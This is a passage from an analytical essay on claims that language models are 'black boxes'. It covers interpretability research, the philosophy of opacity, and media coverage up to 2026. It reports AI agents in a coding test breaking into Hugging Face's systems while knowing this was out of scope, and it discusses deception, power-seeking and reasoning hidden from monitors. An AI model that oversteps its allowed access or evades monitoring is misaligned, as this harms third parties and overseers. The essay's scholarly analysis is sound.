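# AI as a black box, and claims to have opened it

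## Language models and the meanings of “black box”

Large language models are the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar assistants. The people who build them often say that nobody understands how they work. Some of the same people say they have begun to see inside the models through interpretability, the research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. Both claims draw on the idea of a "black box", a phrase that engineers, sociologists and philosophers have used in different ways since the 1950s. Being unable to see inside a model can mean several quite different things, and whether either claim is true depends on which one the speaker means and on what a language model consists of.

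### How a language model is built and run

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. To write a sentence, a program runs the model, picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Almost all current models use a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because it is small and anyone can download it. Its smallest version has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It replaces each token of the prompt with a list of 768 numbers, looked up in a table and adjusted for the token's position, and passes these lists through 12 layers. In each layer, an operation called attention first calculates, for every token, how much to draw on each earlier token, and adds a weighted mixture of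 their information to that token's list. Then 3,072 neurons process each list separately. Each neuron multiplies the 768 numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed curve that turns strongly negative totals into numbers close to zero. The layer adds the neurons' combined output to the list and passes the result on. After the last layer, the model scores each token in the vocabulary by multiplying the final list, number by number, by a list stored for that token and adding up the products.

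The weights are the numbers that stay the same from one prompt to the next. The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million of them, and the largest current models have trillions. The activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes for each prompt.

A training program, not a person, sets the weights, which start out random. The program feeds the network real text, has it predict each token from the ones before, and measures the error, or loss, as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.66 means a loss of about 0.42, and a probability of 0.09 means a loss of about 2.4. The program then uses calculus to find, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would have reduced the loss, and moves the weight a little that way. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and η is a small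 step size. For a large model, the program does this over trillions of tokens. Developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant by making more small changes to the same weights, training it on examples of good answers, ratings of its replies and tasks with checkable results. The code that programmers write describes the layers and the procedure for adjusting the weights, but contains no rules for answering questions.

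### One word, with every number printed out

Given the prompt "The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because the suitcase was too", a good model will continue with "small". To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only four possible next tokens, with invented last-layer scores shown below. GPT-2 would produce 50,257 scores. To get probabilities, the model raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, here 225.8.

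| Token | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | 5.0 | 148.4 | 0.66 |
| full | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.24 |
| big | 3.0 | 20.1 | 0.09 |
| heavy | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.01 |

One can trace the top score for "small" a long way back through GPT-2. "Small" scored highest because the final list of 768 numbers matched its stored list better than any other stored list. That final list is the sum of what the lookup table and the 12 layers added, and every contribution can be read. For the 13 words of the prompt, GPT-2's neurons and the lists passed between its layers come to about 600,000 activations, which a few lines of code can save to a file.

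The file does not show why the network chose "small". The network may have used something like a representation of containers and contents. Perhaps "suitcase was too" is followed by "small" more often than by "big" in the training text, whatever went before. Or the network may have memorised the answer, since sentences about trophies and suitcases are a stock test of language software. All three explanations fit the word and the printout, but they imply different behaviour on other sentences. Given "The suitcase would not fit in the locker because the suitcase was too", a network that relies on the common phrase will still put "small" instead of "big".

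Language models are hard to follow partly because they do so much arithmetic. GPT-2 does roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so a person doing one a second without sleep would need about four years per token. With a trillion weights in use, each token would take more than 30,000 years. The philosopher Paul Humphreys suggested that a process too fast and complex to follow would become transparent if somebody could slow it down and examine each step. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel argues that even after such an examination we might not understand how all the steps work together to produce the result. With the input and the weights, Creel writes, one can trace every neuron's response and predict how a network will classify an image, but still not know why the network gets the image right or how much each neuron contributed.

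Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply this missing account by identifying a network's parts and the steps they carry out. Many single neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are patterns of activation that they can associate with one concept. One tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. IBM's undated explainer *What is black box AI?* mentions a well-known case in which Anthropic's researchers found the combination of neurons in their Claude 3 Sonnet model that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. A circuit is a set of connected neurons or features that together perform an identifiable step. For the suitcase sentence, a convincing circuit would contain parts that track what is supposed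 to go inside what, and altering those parts would change the word. Some developers also use white-box monitors, which check a model's activations as well as its text for signs of unwanted behaviour.

### The sealed box and the settled box

The term "black box" comes from electrical engineering. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, gave it a chapter in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He described an engineer who receives a sealed box and must deduce as much as possible about its contents by applying whatever voltages or shocks they choose to its input terminals and watching its output terminals. He mentioned a secret bomb-sight that had developed a fault, where somebody had to decide without opening it whether to send it for repair or scrap it. Ashby thought a clinician testing the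 speech of a patient with brain damage faces the same problem, as does a child working out what a door handle does.

Ashby drew two conclusions that apply directly to language models. The first is that the record of inputs and outputs already contains everything an experimenter can learn from a sealed box, and analysis can only rearrange that record. The second is that the record never determines the mechanism. If a current flows only when two relays are both switched on, the box could contain two contacts in series or any of an unlimited number of other networks. A heavy wheel on a spring and an electrical circuit can, with the right settings, match each other through any number of tests. Similarly, someone who has only the text cannot determine which of the rival explanations of "small" is correct, because a further test may eliminate one of them but others will always fit.

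In this usage, a device is a black box because the observer sees it only from the outside. Its contents may or may not be hard to understand once someone opens it. The bomb-sight, for example, was a black box even though somebody had designed it.

In *Science in Action* (1987), the French sociologist Bruno Latour took the term "black box" from the cyberneticians and applied it to things people no longer need to look into. His example is John Whittaker, a computer scientist who in 1985 displays a picture of the DNA double helix on an Eclipse computer at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. In 1951 nobody knew whether DNA had two strands or three, and in 1980 the Eclipse was a late and unreliable prototype surrounded by engineers. By 1985 the double helix and the computer are both routine, and only their inputs and outputs matter to Whittaker. In the glossary of *Pandora's Hope* (1999), Latour calls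 this process blackboxing and describes a paradox in which science and technology become more opaque the more they succeed, because successful technical work disappears from view.

Parts of a language model fit this description well. Engineers load the transformer from a software library without consulting the 2017 paper, and users treat a chatbot much as Whittaker treated the Eclipse. The trained weights do not fit it. Whittaker could find out what was in the box by reading a textbook on the gene or the computer's manual, but no manual explains the weights, and no team ever argued over what each one should do.

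### Hidden, not yet understood, beyond understanding

At a university's "AI Day" in November 2026, the physicist Barak Shoshany asked the audience which groups of people fully understand how modern AIs work. The answer on the slide was that no one does and that AIs are black boxes. James Henry, who was there to give a short talk with the opposite message, responded in a blog post, *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (2026). Henry agreed that no one fully understands modern AIs but objected to calling them black boxes. Henry wrote that the slide had merged the claim that we cannot look inside AIs with the claim that we have not finished understanding what we see there.

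That is the right distinction, and it needs one addition, because some people go further and hold that nobody could ever understand such a system. Someone who calls a model a black box may therefore mean any of these:

- The inside is hidden. The owner has the weights, the training data or the instructions given to the model, and keeps them from others.
- The inside is not yet understood. People can inspect it, and cannot yet explain what they find.
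- The inside is beyond understanding. No human being could explain it, even with full access and unlimited time.

The best-known scholarly classification uses different categories. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which discusses spam filters, credit scoring and other systems that sort people and messages, distinguishes three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the nature and scale of machine learning itself. Secrecy corresponds to the hidden inside. Burrell, as quoted by Creel, describes the opacity of machine learning as a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and the demands of human-scale reasoning. That could describe an inside that people do not yet understand or one that they never will, depending on whether anyone can close the gap. Technical illiteracy corresponds to none of the three meanings, because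 somebody does have the knowledge. It is still easily mistaken for them, because a reader who cannot follow the research may conclude that no such knowledge exists.

The remedies differ too. A company can end secrecy by disclosing facts it already holds, such as training data, test results or the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every conversation). The remedy for illiteracy is teaching. Only the mismatch calls for interpretability research, because a company could disclose everything it has without making its model's learned workings any clearer.

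Creel sets aside secrecy and technical illiteracy and asks what remains opaque to skilled people with full access. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. In her example of a run problem, cosmic rays flip bits in the memory of a telescope on a balloon, which no study of the program would reveal. She holds that any of the three can exist without the others.

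By this scheme, GPT-2 is more transparent in some respects than in others. Its code is short and well documented, and the saved activations, together with the prompt and the weights, make a run about as transparent as a run can be. Creel points out in a footnote that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one the network ends up with. People wrote the learning algorithm and know it thoroughly, but they don't understand the learned one well enough to answer the suitcase question. Much of the disagreement over whether "we know how these systems work" comes from people having different algorithms in mind.

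Creel thinks research can reduce this kind of opacity. Others, writing about systems without machine learning, have been less hopeful. The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that in some complex climate models, no method can trace success and failure to particular components, because programmers have patched the models so often. Humphreys concluded that where opacity cannot be removed, scientists should stop insisting on transparency and judge by trial and error. Creel finds this premature, because partial transparency of one kind is often available and often enough for the purpose.

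Humphreys defines a process as opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning everything about it that matters for knowledge. The same model can therefore be opaque to a user and less so to a researcher, or opaque in 2026 and not in 2036, so a claim of permanent opacity has to establish more than opacity today. The philosopher Florian Boge, in work with Paul Grünke, adds degrees of opacity. A process is essentially opaque to someone who cannot know all the relevant elements, and fundamentally opaque if no one can.

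Much then depends on what counts as "relevant". If every weight counts, no human mind can grasp a large model, but the same is true of an ordinary weather forecast, and few people find that alarming. If a higher-level description is enough, as when a chemist describes a gas by its pressure without listing the molecules, then the question is whether such a description exists for a trained network, and the network's size doesn't settle that. In a 2026 book chapter, Claus Beisbart gives the lack of informative higher-level descriptions as one cause of what people call opacity in machine learning, alongside the kind that Humphreys defined. Beisbart says that researchers "currently" lack them. In Beisbart's view, people can then either use "opacity" as an umbrella term for several difficulties or reserve it for a single, more specific problem that does much to explain them.

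He also wrote *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy published in October 2026. The entry describes AI as a technology that people still struggle to understand fully, and its successes as "not (yet) fully understood". The brackets around "yet" fairly reflect where the matter stands among philosophers, because most of the evidence concerns what people do not understand now, and a separate argument is needed to show that they never will.

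### A chatbot, a download and a worm

Common usage ignores these distinctions. IBM's explainer separates systems that developers close on purpose, often to protect intellectual property, from "organic" black boxes, whose creators do not know exactly what happens inside them. It also calls both OpenAI's ChatGPT and Meta's Llama black boxes, although anyone can download Llama's weights, while outsiders can reach ChatGPT's models only through OpenAI's service.

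Someone who uses a model through a company's service is in the position of Ashby's engineer, able to analyse only the text that goes in and the text that comes out. The network isn't the only thing hidden from them, since the company may also add a system prompt, filter the replies or switch between models without notice. IBM gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model that writes out reasoning before it answers. Users saw an account of the steps, but OpenAI withheld the raw reasoning. A company could reveal all of this. Its own staff can already see it, but the model's activations are as unexplained to them as to everyone else. The same product is therefore a black box in two senses, hidden and unexplained, and which sense matters depends on who is asking.

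An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and inspect, removes much of the secrecy but not the lack of understanding. IBM's explainer calls such models "ultimately black boxes" because users still cannot interpret what happens in each layer. It also says that people can see the input and output layers but do not know what happens in the "hidden layers". The name is misleading, because "hidden" is a technical term for any layer between input and output, and anyone who downloads the model can view every number in those layers. Some secrecy usually remains, because a company can publish the weights but keep the training data private. A researcher could not then search that data to check whether the model had memorised the suitcase sentence.

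Henry compares open-weight models to *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 nerve cells, and biologists have had the complete diagram of how they connect since the 1980s, but people still argue about what the wiring does and why. The worm is open to inspection, and Henry sees no more reason to call it a black box than to call a downloaded model one. On this view, incomplete understanding is normal in a young science.

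The worm shows that people can have a system's full diagram for decades without understanding the system. It offers less reassurance that language models will be understood, because even the smallest GPT-2, which is tiny by the standards of 2026, has 36,864 neurons of the kind described above, some 120 times as many as the worm. But the worm's diagram is a much poorer starting point than a file of weights. It shows which cells connect, but leaves largely open how strongly they affect one another, whether a connection excites or inhibits, and what chemical signals pass outside the wiring. Anyone with a model's weights has the exact equivalent of all this, can rerun the same computation as often as they like, and can switch off one pattern of activation to see what changes. Neuroscientists can do these things only roughly.

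They do have long experience of how measurements on a living brain can mislead. At the same event, Henry met a researcher whose laboratory records the brain's electrical response to sentences with and without a grammatical error. The two responses differed clearly when volunteers had to answer questions about what they read, but the difference disappeared when they only read. Researchers who find a pattern inside a language model on one kind of prompt have the same reason to check whether it appears on another.

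None of the three cases involves a system whose inner workings are known to be beyond understanding. Forty years of incomplete success with 302 cells is some evidence that the problem is hard, but it does not show that it is insoluble. Henry doubts that perfect understanding of AI is achievable but does not see that as a reason to stop trying.

### Five things to understand about a model

Even when nobody is hiding anything, the phrase "understanding how it works" is too broad. A person can have one of the following kinds of understanding without the others.

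1. Its design and training: the architecture, the training code, the text that went in, and the later training that made an assistant of it. People wrote or selected all of this, so where an outsider does not know it, somebody else usually does.

2. Why training works so well. The complete recipe would not explain why small corrections to next-token predictions produce a network that copes with text it has never met. Beisbart's encyclopedia entry mentions this as a puzzle for computer scientists, separate from the puzzle of why a system gives a particular output.

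3. The mechanisms it has learned, which is to say the algorithm that the weights carry out. A summary of American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) calls the programming that results from training "a bit of a mystery to engineers", and adds that people cannot repair a technology they do not understand. The second half is too strong, since developers change a model's behaviour all the time by training it further. They have much more trouble finding out what else they changed.

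4. The reason for one output, such as "small" in the suitcase sentence. Creel warns that tracing a single path through a program, however successfully, does not make the whole program transparent. The reverse shortcut fails as well, because a general account of a model need not settle which of its mechanisms was at work in a given case. Some methods never open the model at all. One called LIME varies the input a little, watches how the output changes and fits a simple formula to the pattern, which can be useful to a doctor who wants a rationale for a computer's diagnosis. Asking the model for its reasons only produces more output, and that output needs explaining in turn.

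5. How it will behave in new situations. A good record can justify some confidence here without any grasp of mechanism. Beisbart's example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has made more than 200 million predictions. Where researchers have compared these with data, a high share have proved very accurate, and it seems reasonable to trust the next one. Records can also deceive. IBM describes an experimental model that appeared to detect COVID in lung x-rays and was in fact responding to marks that doctors had made on the images, which were commoner on the positive ones. With language models there is the further problem, which Shoshany raised in his talk, that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Knowing the mechanism would help with both, though even that does not guarantee a forecast: for some computations, Creel notes,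 the only way to find out the result is to run them.

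## The two claims as they have been made since 2023

On 30 July 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the news site Axios wrote in *AI's scariest mystery* that the people who design AI often can't predict or explain what it does. It called this "common knowledge among AI's builders". It quoted Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, who had written in the *New York Times* that it was not clear how and why the models worked, "not even to the scientists and programmers who build them".

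Axios wrongly attributed the difficulty partly to randomness, since a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. The randomness comes from how the program chooses among tokens that the model has already scored, and a developer can switch it off. The scores would be just as hard to explain if the chatbot always gave the same answer.

Axios also quoted Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, who disagreed. He had tweeted that "the blackboxness of neural networks is vastly exaggerated" and that researchers had "fantastic tools to reverse engineer them". He thought the obstacles were cultural and political, because people admire building more than understanding, and money goes to companies rather than to research on social impact. Karp and Narayanan could both have been right, since Karp was talking about what people knew in 2023 and Narayanan about what they could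 find out if they tried harder.

### Anthropic's announcement of May 2024

In October 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that it had matched patterns of activation to concepts in a very small experimental model. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, published on 21 May 2024, reported that Anthropic had done the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, which customers were then using. Its researchers broke down activations from the model's middle layer into millions of features. They then turned some features up to check that they affected what Claude wrote. Claude said it was the Golden Gate Bridge when researchers turned up the feature for the bridge and asked about its physical form. It also wrote a scam email, which it would normally have refused to do, when they turned up a feature for scam emails far enough.

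Anthropic made both claims in the first two paragraphs of its announcement. It called the work "the first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model", and then wrote, "We mostly treat AI models as a black box". It added that opening the box doesn't necessarily help, because inside is a long list of numbers without a clear meaning. Anthropic thus moved explicitly from the engineers' black box, which is sealed, to one whose contents can be seen but not understood. An undated Anthropic information sheet also concedes that people who look inside "don't immediately understand what we're seeing".

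Near the end of the announcement, Anthropic wrote that "the work has really just begun" and described its limits. The features it had found were a small subset of the concepts the model had learned, and finding them all by the same method would take far more computing power than training the model had. Knowing what a model represents doesn't show how it uses the representations, and nobody had yet shown that the safety-related features could make a model safer.

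Journalists made the two claims together. Billy Perrigo's article for *TIME* was headlined *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work. A New Discovery Could Change That* (2024). The next day, Kevin Roose's *Artificial intelligence black boxes just got a little less mysterious* (2024), in *The New York Times*, opened by saying that nobody really knows how the systems work. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) described models as "inscrutable 'black boxes'" one sentence after reporting Anthropic's detailed look inside one. GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* covered the same work.

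The phrases "could change that" and "a little less mysterious" are cautious and fair. Perrigo and Axios both reported that a complete catalogue of features would take more computing than the original training. Neither mentioned that the features came from a single layer, which is the clearest reason not to call the result a map of a brain. Perrigo also quoted Chris Olah, who led the research, as saying that really understanding such systems "would require a lot of progress". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Perrigo that the company was starting to make progress on "an X-ray, or an MRI" of a model. A year later he built an essay around that comparison.

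### Altman in Geneva

On 30 May 2024, nine days after Anthropic's announcement, Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, interviewed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who joined by video link, at a United Nations summit on AI in Geneva. The wording below comes from Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), a machine-made transcript that contains some obvious slips.

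Thompson brought up a 2023 conversation Altman had had with Patrick Collison, the founder of the payments company Stripe. As Thompson recalled it, Altman had said he would worry much less about AI if people could understand what was happening inside a model, even in one neuron. Thompson asked whether he had solved the problem. "We certainly have not solved interpretability," Altman replied. He said some of the work excited him, but that it was nowhere near finished.

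Thompson then asked whether that was a reason to stop releasing more powerful models. Altman answered that "we don't understand what's happening in your brain at a neuron-by-neuron level" either, but that we know people can follow rules and explain their thinking. He added that the behaviour of OpenAI's systems was "extremely well characterized".

This answer addresses how reliably a model behaves instead of how it works. That is reasonable, and people rely on one another in the same way. But they do so after long experience of other people with similar brains, while Thompson was asking about models that didn't exist yet and had no record. Altman's other comparison is even weaker, because a model's explanation of its own thinking is just more output.

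When Thompson asked about breakthroughs, Altman named the Golden Gate Bridge work, which a competitor had done. A news site in the Philippines then ran the headline *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn’t understand how AI works*, and reported that he had given no satisfactory answer when asked how "GPT" works. Thompson had asked a narrower question about controlling what a model will teach people by changing its internals as well as its interface. Altman's reply was about the mechanisms a model has learned, but the headline also covers the model's design and training, which were the work of OpenAI's own staff.

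### The box opens again

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which follows how a model's features activate one another as it produces an answer, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Fortune* published Jeremy Kahn's *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’* (2025) on 27 March. VentureBeat wrote that even the creators of such models "often don't understand exactly how they arrive at particular responses", then described how the new techniques let researchers map the pathways. TechSpot called language models "one of the least understood mass-market technologies ever" and presented Anthropic's technique as an attempt to change that. Javier Pastor's *AI Models Have Always Been a Big Black Box*, whose headline ended with "Until Now", also covered an Anthropic tool.

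News reports said that Anthropic looked inside the black box in May 2024 and opened it in March 2025. Each piece of research added something, but journalists described the starting point in the same words both times, so the headlines didn't show how much the earlier work had explained or how much remained unexplained.

### Amodei's essay, passage by passage

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, which Amodei published in April 2025, is the fullest statement of both claims by one person. Its details matter because later articles quote only a sentence or two of it.

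In the second paragraph, Amodei writes that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He later says that when a system summarises a report, its developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level," why it chose certain words or why it sometimes gets something wrong. In a footnote, he adds that developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, but poorly understand the mechanisms that emerge from these. His position is therefore that developers know a good deal about how to make models, but understand little about how trained models work and why they give particular outputs.

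He calls the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He supports this by contrasting AI with ordinary software, where a video-game character speaks a line because somebody programmed it in. The footnote also lists things that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes and brain development. These don't refute him, because they aren't products that a company designs and sells. But they make his claim depend heavily on the word "technology", and software is the only older technology he compares with AI.

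Amodei then argues that because developers can't see inside a model, they can't rule out that it has learned to deceive people or seek power. He gives the same reason for why they have found no solid real-world evidence that any model does so, since nobody can "catch the models red-handed". This argument is hard to test because it fits a lack of evidence as well as it would fit a discovery. Amodei partly concedes this, calling the existing arguments about deception and power-seeking vague and saying he can sympathise with people who find them unconvincing. He expects that if compelling evidence ever appears, it will most likely come from interpretability.

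Amodei's remedy is the "MRI", which he describes in two ways. At the start it is an instrument that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". Later it is a checkup with "a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues", such as lying, power-seeking and weaknesses to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules). The second is much easier to build and closer to what a hospital scanner does. A radiologist can find a tumour without knowing how the brain produces speech. Similarly, a company could build the second kind of MRI and still be unable to explain most of what its model does. Amodei adds that developers should be very hesitant to train a model on the results of the scan, because the scan would then stop being an independent check.

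The essay gives three dates that are hard to reconcile. Amodei writes that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, which means between 2030 and 2035. Yet Anthropic's own goal is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which as of December 2026 is at most about a year away. Amodei doesn't say whether this goal is much more modest than the diagnosis he predicts, or whether Anthropic is aiming to achieve it years ahead of his forecast.

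He also doesn't say how anyone would know that a tool had found "most" problems, when nobody has a full list of a model's problems to compare against. One partial solution is to plant a problem, though it has to be one that somebody already knows how to describe. He describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams looked for it. Several teams found it, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

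Amodei ends the essay by asking researchers to join the field, mentioning openings at Anthropic, and urging Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on interpretability. Anthropic is investing in interpretability startups, including Goodfire, and plans to use interpretability to win customers who need explanations for decisions. He writes that competitors who don't want that to happen should invest in interpretability too.

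He wants two things from governments. The first is a light rule requiring companies to publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposes making the scans compulsory, arguing that nobody yet knows what such a law should require. The rule would therefore bring disclosure, but no new understanding of the models. The second is restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, so that democracies gain a lead of a year or two and can use part of it to get interpretability ready. He says that he has long supported such controls and that both policies are good ideas anyway. This makes them easier to defend, but it also means they don't depend much on the argument about opacity.

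Amodei considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how very powerful systems work, but he does not ask any company to hold back a model that it doesn't understand. In a footnote, he doubts that companies could slow down even within democratic countries, because so much money is at stake. Thompson's question in Geneva applies to Amodei as much as to Altman, and Amodei's answer is to speed up the research.

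### Two summers at Axios

On 9 June 2025 Axios' regular column *Behind the Curtain* (2025) called it an "indisputable truth" that the companies don't know exactly why or how their models work. Its evidence included Altman's remark "We certainly have not solved interpretability", Amodei's second paragraph, and an explanation that Axios had requested from ChatGPT and that somebody at OpenAI had checked. Anthropic said in a statement that the problem was urgent and that its dedicated research team had made "significant strides". A week later the next *Behind the Curtain* (2025) repeated that the models were a mystery to their makers, but said that the makers do know the training data and the "general patterns" that the models use.

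Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column returned to the subject on 4 September 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios wrote that the makers of AI "admit they can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it" and "don't know exactly how it thinks". It said the release made the race to understand the models more urgent, then quoted a line Altman had posted on X three days before the column: "AI is getting extremely capable; no one fully understands the consequences of this."

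Altman was writing about the model's consequences for the world, though in that position the line reads as a confession about how the models work. His post defended releasing the model in spite of those consequences. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* (2026) gives more of the post, in which Altman says that caution is warranted, that safeguards must advance along with capabilities, and that OpenAI feels a tension between excitement and anxiety. The blogger Manton Reece, in *Astra* (2026), quotes a further passage arguing that people need to know where AI is heading and "how models perform in the real world". On 2 September Altman told Axios (2026) that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", again while explaining why care was needed.

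Axios quoted Altman accurately, but his remark was about consequences and is not evidence that OpenAI fails to understand its models. Somebody in 1900 could have known what every part of a car engine did without knowing what cars would do to cities, although ignorance of mechanisms does make consequences harder to foresee. The Geneva remark would have been evidence, and Axios had used it that way 15 months before. TechRadar's headline strayed further from Altman's remark, calling Astra "a model so powerful that we may never fully understand it". It applied a remark about consequences to the model itself and changed "no one fully understands" to "may never fully understand".

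A second Axios story on 4 September, *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), was mainly about the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that a new technique in Astra might make its reasoning less transparent, which OpenAI disputed. Axios described the fear as thinking moving into "a hidden layer". Language models have always had hidden layers, but researchers worry that a model could do more of its work there before it writes anything they can read. That would be a serious loss for anyone monitoring the model, though "unknowable" is the wrong word, since the developer could still record every activation.

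The *Behind the Curtain* column of 4 September then turned to interpretability. Google DeepMind had released a large open set of tools the previous December, which it described as "a microscope" that let researchers "look inside models, see what they're thinking about". The researchers were looking for "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state". Axios also quoted Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who thought checking models for bad aims was becoming "really hard" and would need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability.

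The column's own example of misbehaviour shows that investigators can learn a good deal without such a microscope. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, given a coding test, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators read in one agent's written reasoning that it knew this was "outside intended scope" and went on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. There was so much material that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. Written reasoning may not give the real cause of what an agent did, but this was evidence of dangerous behaviour outside a laboratory, and it reached investigators by a route that Amodei had thought less likely.

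### Stating the problem and offering the remedy

In many of these texts, the speaker says first that nobody understands the models, then that this makes them hard to trust, then that the speaker's own researchers have begun to understand them, and finally that the work needs more people, money or time. Anthropic's 2024 announcement follows this order, starting with the black box and ending with job openings. Its 2025 statement to Axios does the same in a few sentences, and Amodei's essay does it at length.

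Medical charities raise money in much the same way, and it isn't dishonest. Someone who studies a disease has to say both that it is dangerous and that research is making progress. But anyone making this kind of argument has a reason to state both points strongly, because the research has to seem necessary and likely to work. Over the course of the argument, "we" also tends to shift from meaning everyone who builds AI to meaning one company.

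Altman was an exception in Geneva, where he credited a competitor with the progress and argued that people could judge a system safe by other means. As a remedy, Narayanan proposed in 2023 that the money go to research outside the companies.

### When the two claims contradict each other

"Nobody understands it" and "we can see inside it" contradict each other only if both claims concern the same object, use the same sense of "understand" and refer to the same date. The object might be a model's mechanisms, its behaviour or its effects on the world, and "understand" might mean having a complete explanation or only a partial view.

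| Text | Same object? | Same sense of "understand"? | Same date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2024 | No: why Claude gives an answer; which concepts one layer represents | No: explaining; identifying | Yes |
| Perrigo's headline, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | No: now; possibly later |
| Altman in Geneva, from Digital Watch, May 2024 | No: neurons; behaviour | No: explaining; having a good record | Yes |
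| Amodei, April 2025 | Yes: why a model chooses its words | Yes, in some passages | Yes |
| Axios, June 2025 | Yes | No: knowing exactly why; making "strides" | Yes |
| Axios, September 2026 | Yes for DeepMind's microscope; no for Altman's line | No: full understanding; a partial view | Yes |

Only Amodei's essay comes close to contradicting itself. He writes that when a generative AI system does something, developers have "no idea" at a precise level why it makes its choices. Later he describes how Claude answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". "One year ago we couldn't trace the thoughts of a neural network," he writes, and "today we can". If the Dallas account is right, developers do have some idea why the model chose that word. The two statements are consistent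 if "no idea" means "usually no idea". That is surely what he meant, since he also says that his researchers have found only a small number of circuits and expect there to be millions. But people quote the "no idea" sentence far more often than the qualification.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told lawmakers that the black-box problem was solved, but Altman later said in Geneva that it certainly was not.

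A text can also pass the test and still be wrong. Pastor's headline is consistent because the models were a black box before the new tool and, according to Pastor, were not one afterwards. But in September 2026 Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, was still asking for new techniques to keep up with the models.

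## What “nobody understands it” gets right and wrong

People who say that nobody understands language models are usually relying on an argument with three premises:

1. Developers train the models instead of writing them.
2. Training leaves mechanisms in the weights that nobody designed.
3. Nobody can read those mechanisms off the weights.

People usually conclude from these premises that nobody understands the models. Space Daily's *The strange truth about today's most powerful AI* (2026) contains a short version of the argument: "The training is understood. The thing the training produces is not." The premises are largely true, but they support a narrower conclusion.

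### Trained, undesigned and hard to read

The first premise is true of the weights, but training doesn't in itself make something hard to understand. Suppose someone uses the procedure that trained GPT-2 to train a model with only two weights, which predicts house prices from floor area. Nobody writes the two numbers, but anyone can see that one is the price of an extra square metre and the other is a fixed starting price. A language model has billions or trillions of weights, and hardly any of them means anything on its own. The argument therefore depends on size and entanglement as much as on training.

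The second premise is also true, but people may still recognise a mechanism that nobody designed. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, nevertheless found that they could work out many human chess concepts from its activations. This doesn't prove that AlphaZero uses those concepts to choose its moves, but it counts against the idea that whatever training produces must be alien.

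The third premise is ambiguous. Someone who opens a file of weights can't see what the network does with them, but researchers have discovered some of the network's mechanisms, though not most, by running experiments on it. Space Daily notes that circuit tracing, according to the researchers behind it, captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on simple prompts.

Knowing the parts doesn't close this gap, as Creel argued. *If we don't understand AI, how can we build it?* (2026), a blog post from the venture capital firm SignalFire, adds a parallel from physics. P. W. Anderson argued in 1972 that people who can reduce everything to simple laws can't necessarily reconstruct the universe from them.

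All three premises are about mechanisms, so they can establish at most that nobody fully understands the mechanisms. A model's developers might still understand its design, or have good grounds for predicting what it will do. At the end of 2026, the five kinds of understanding stand roughly as follows.

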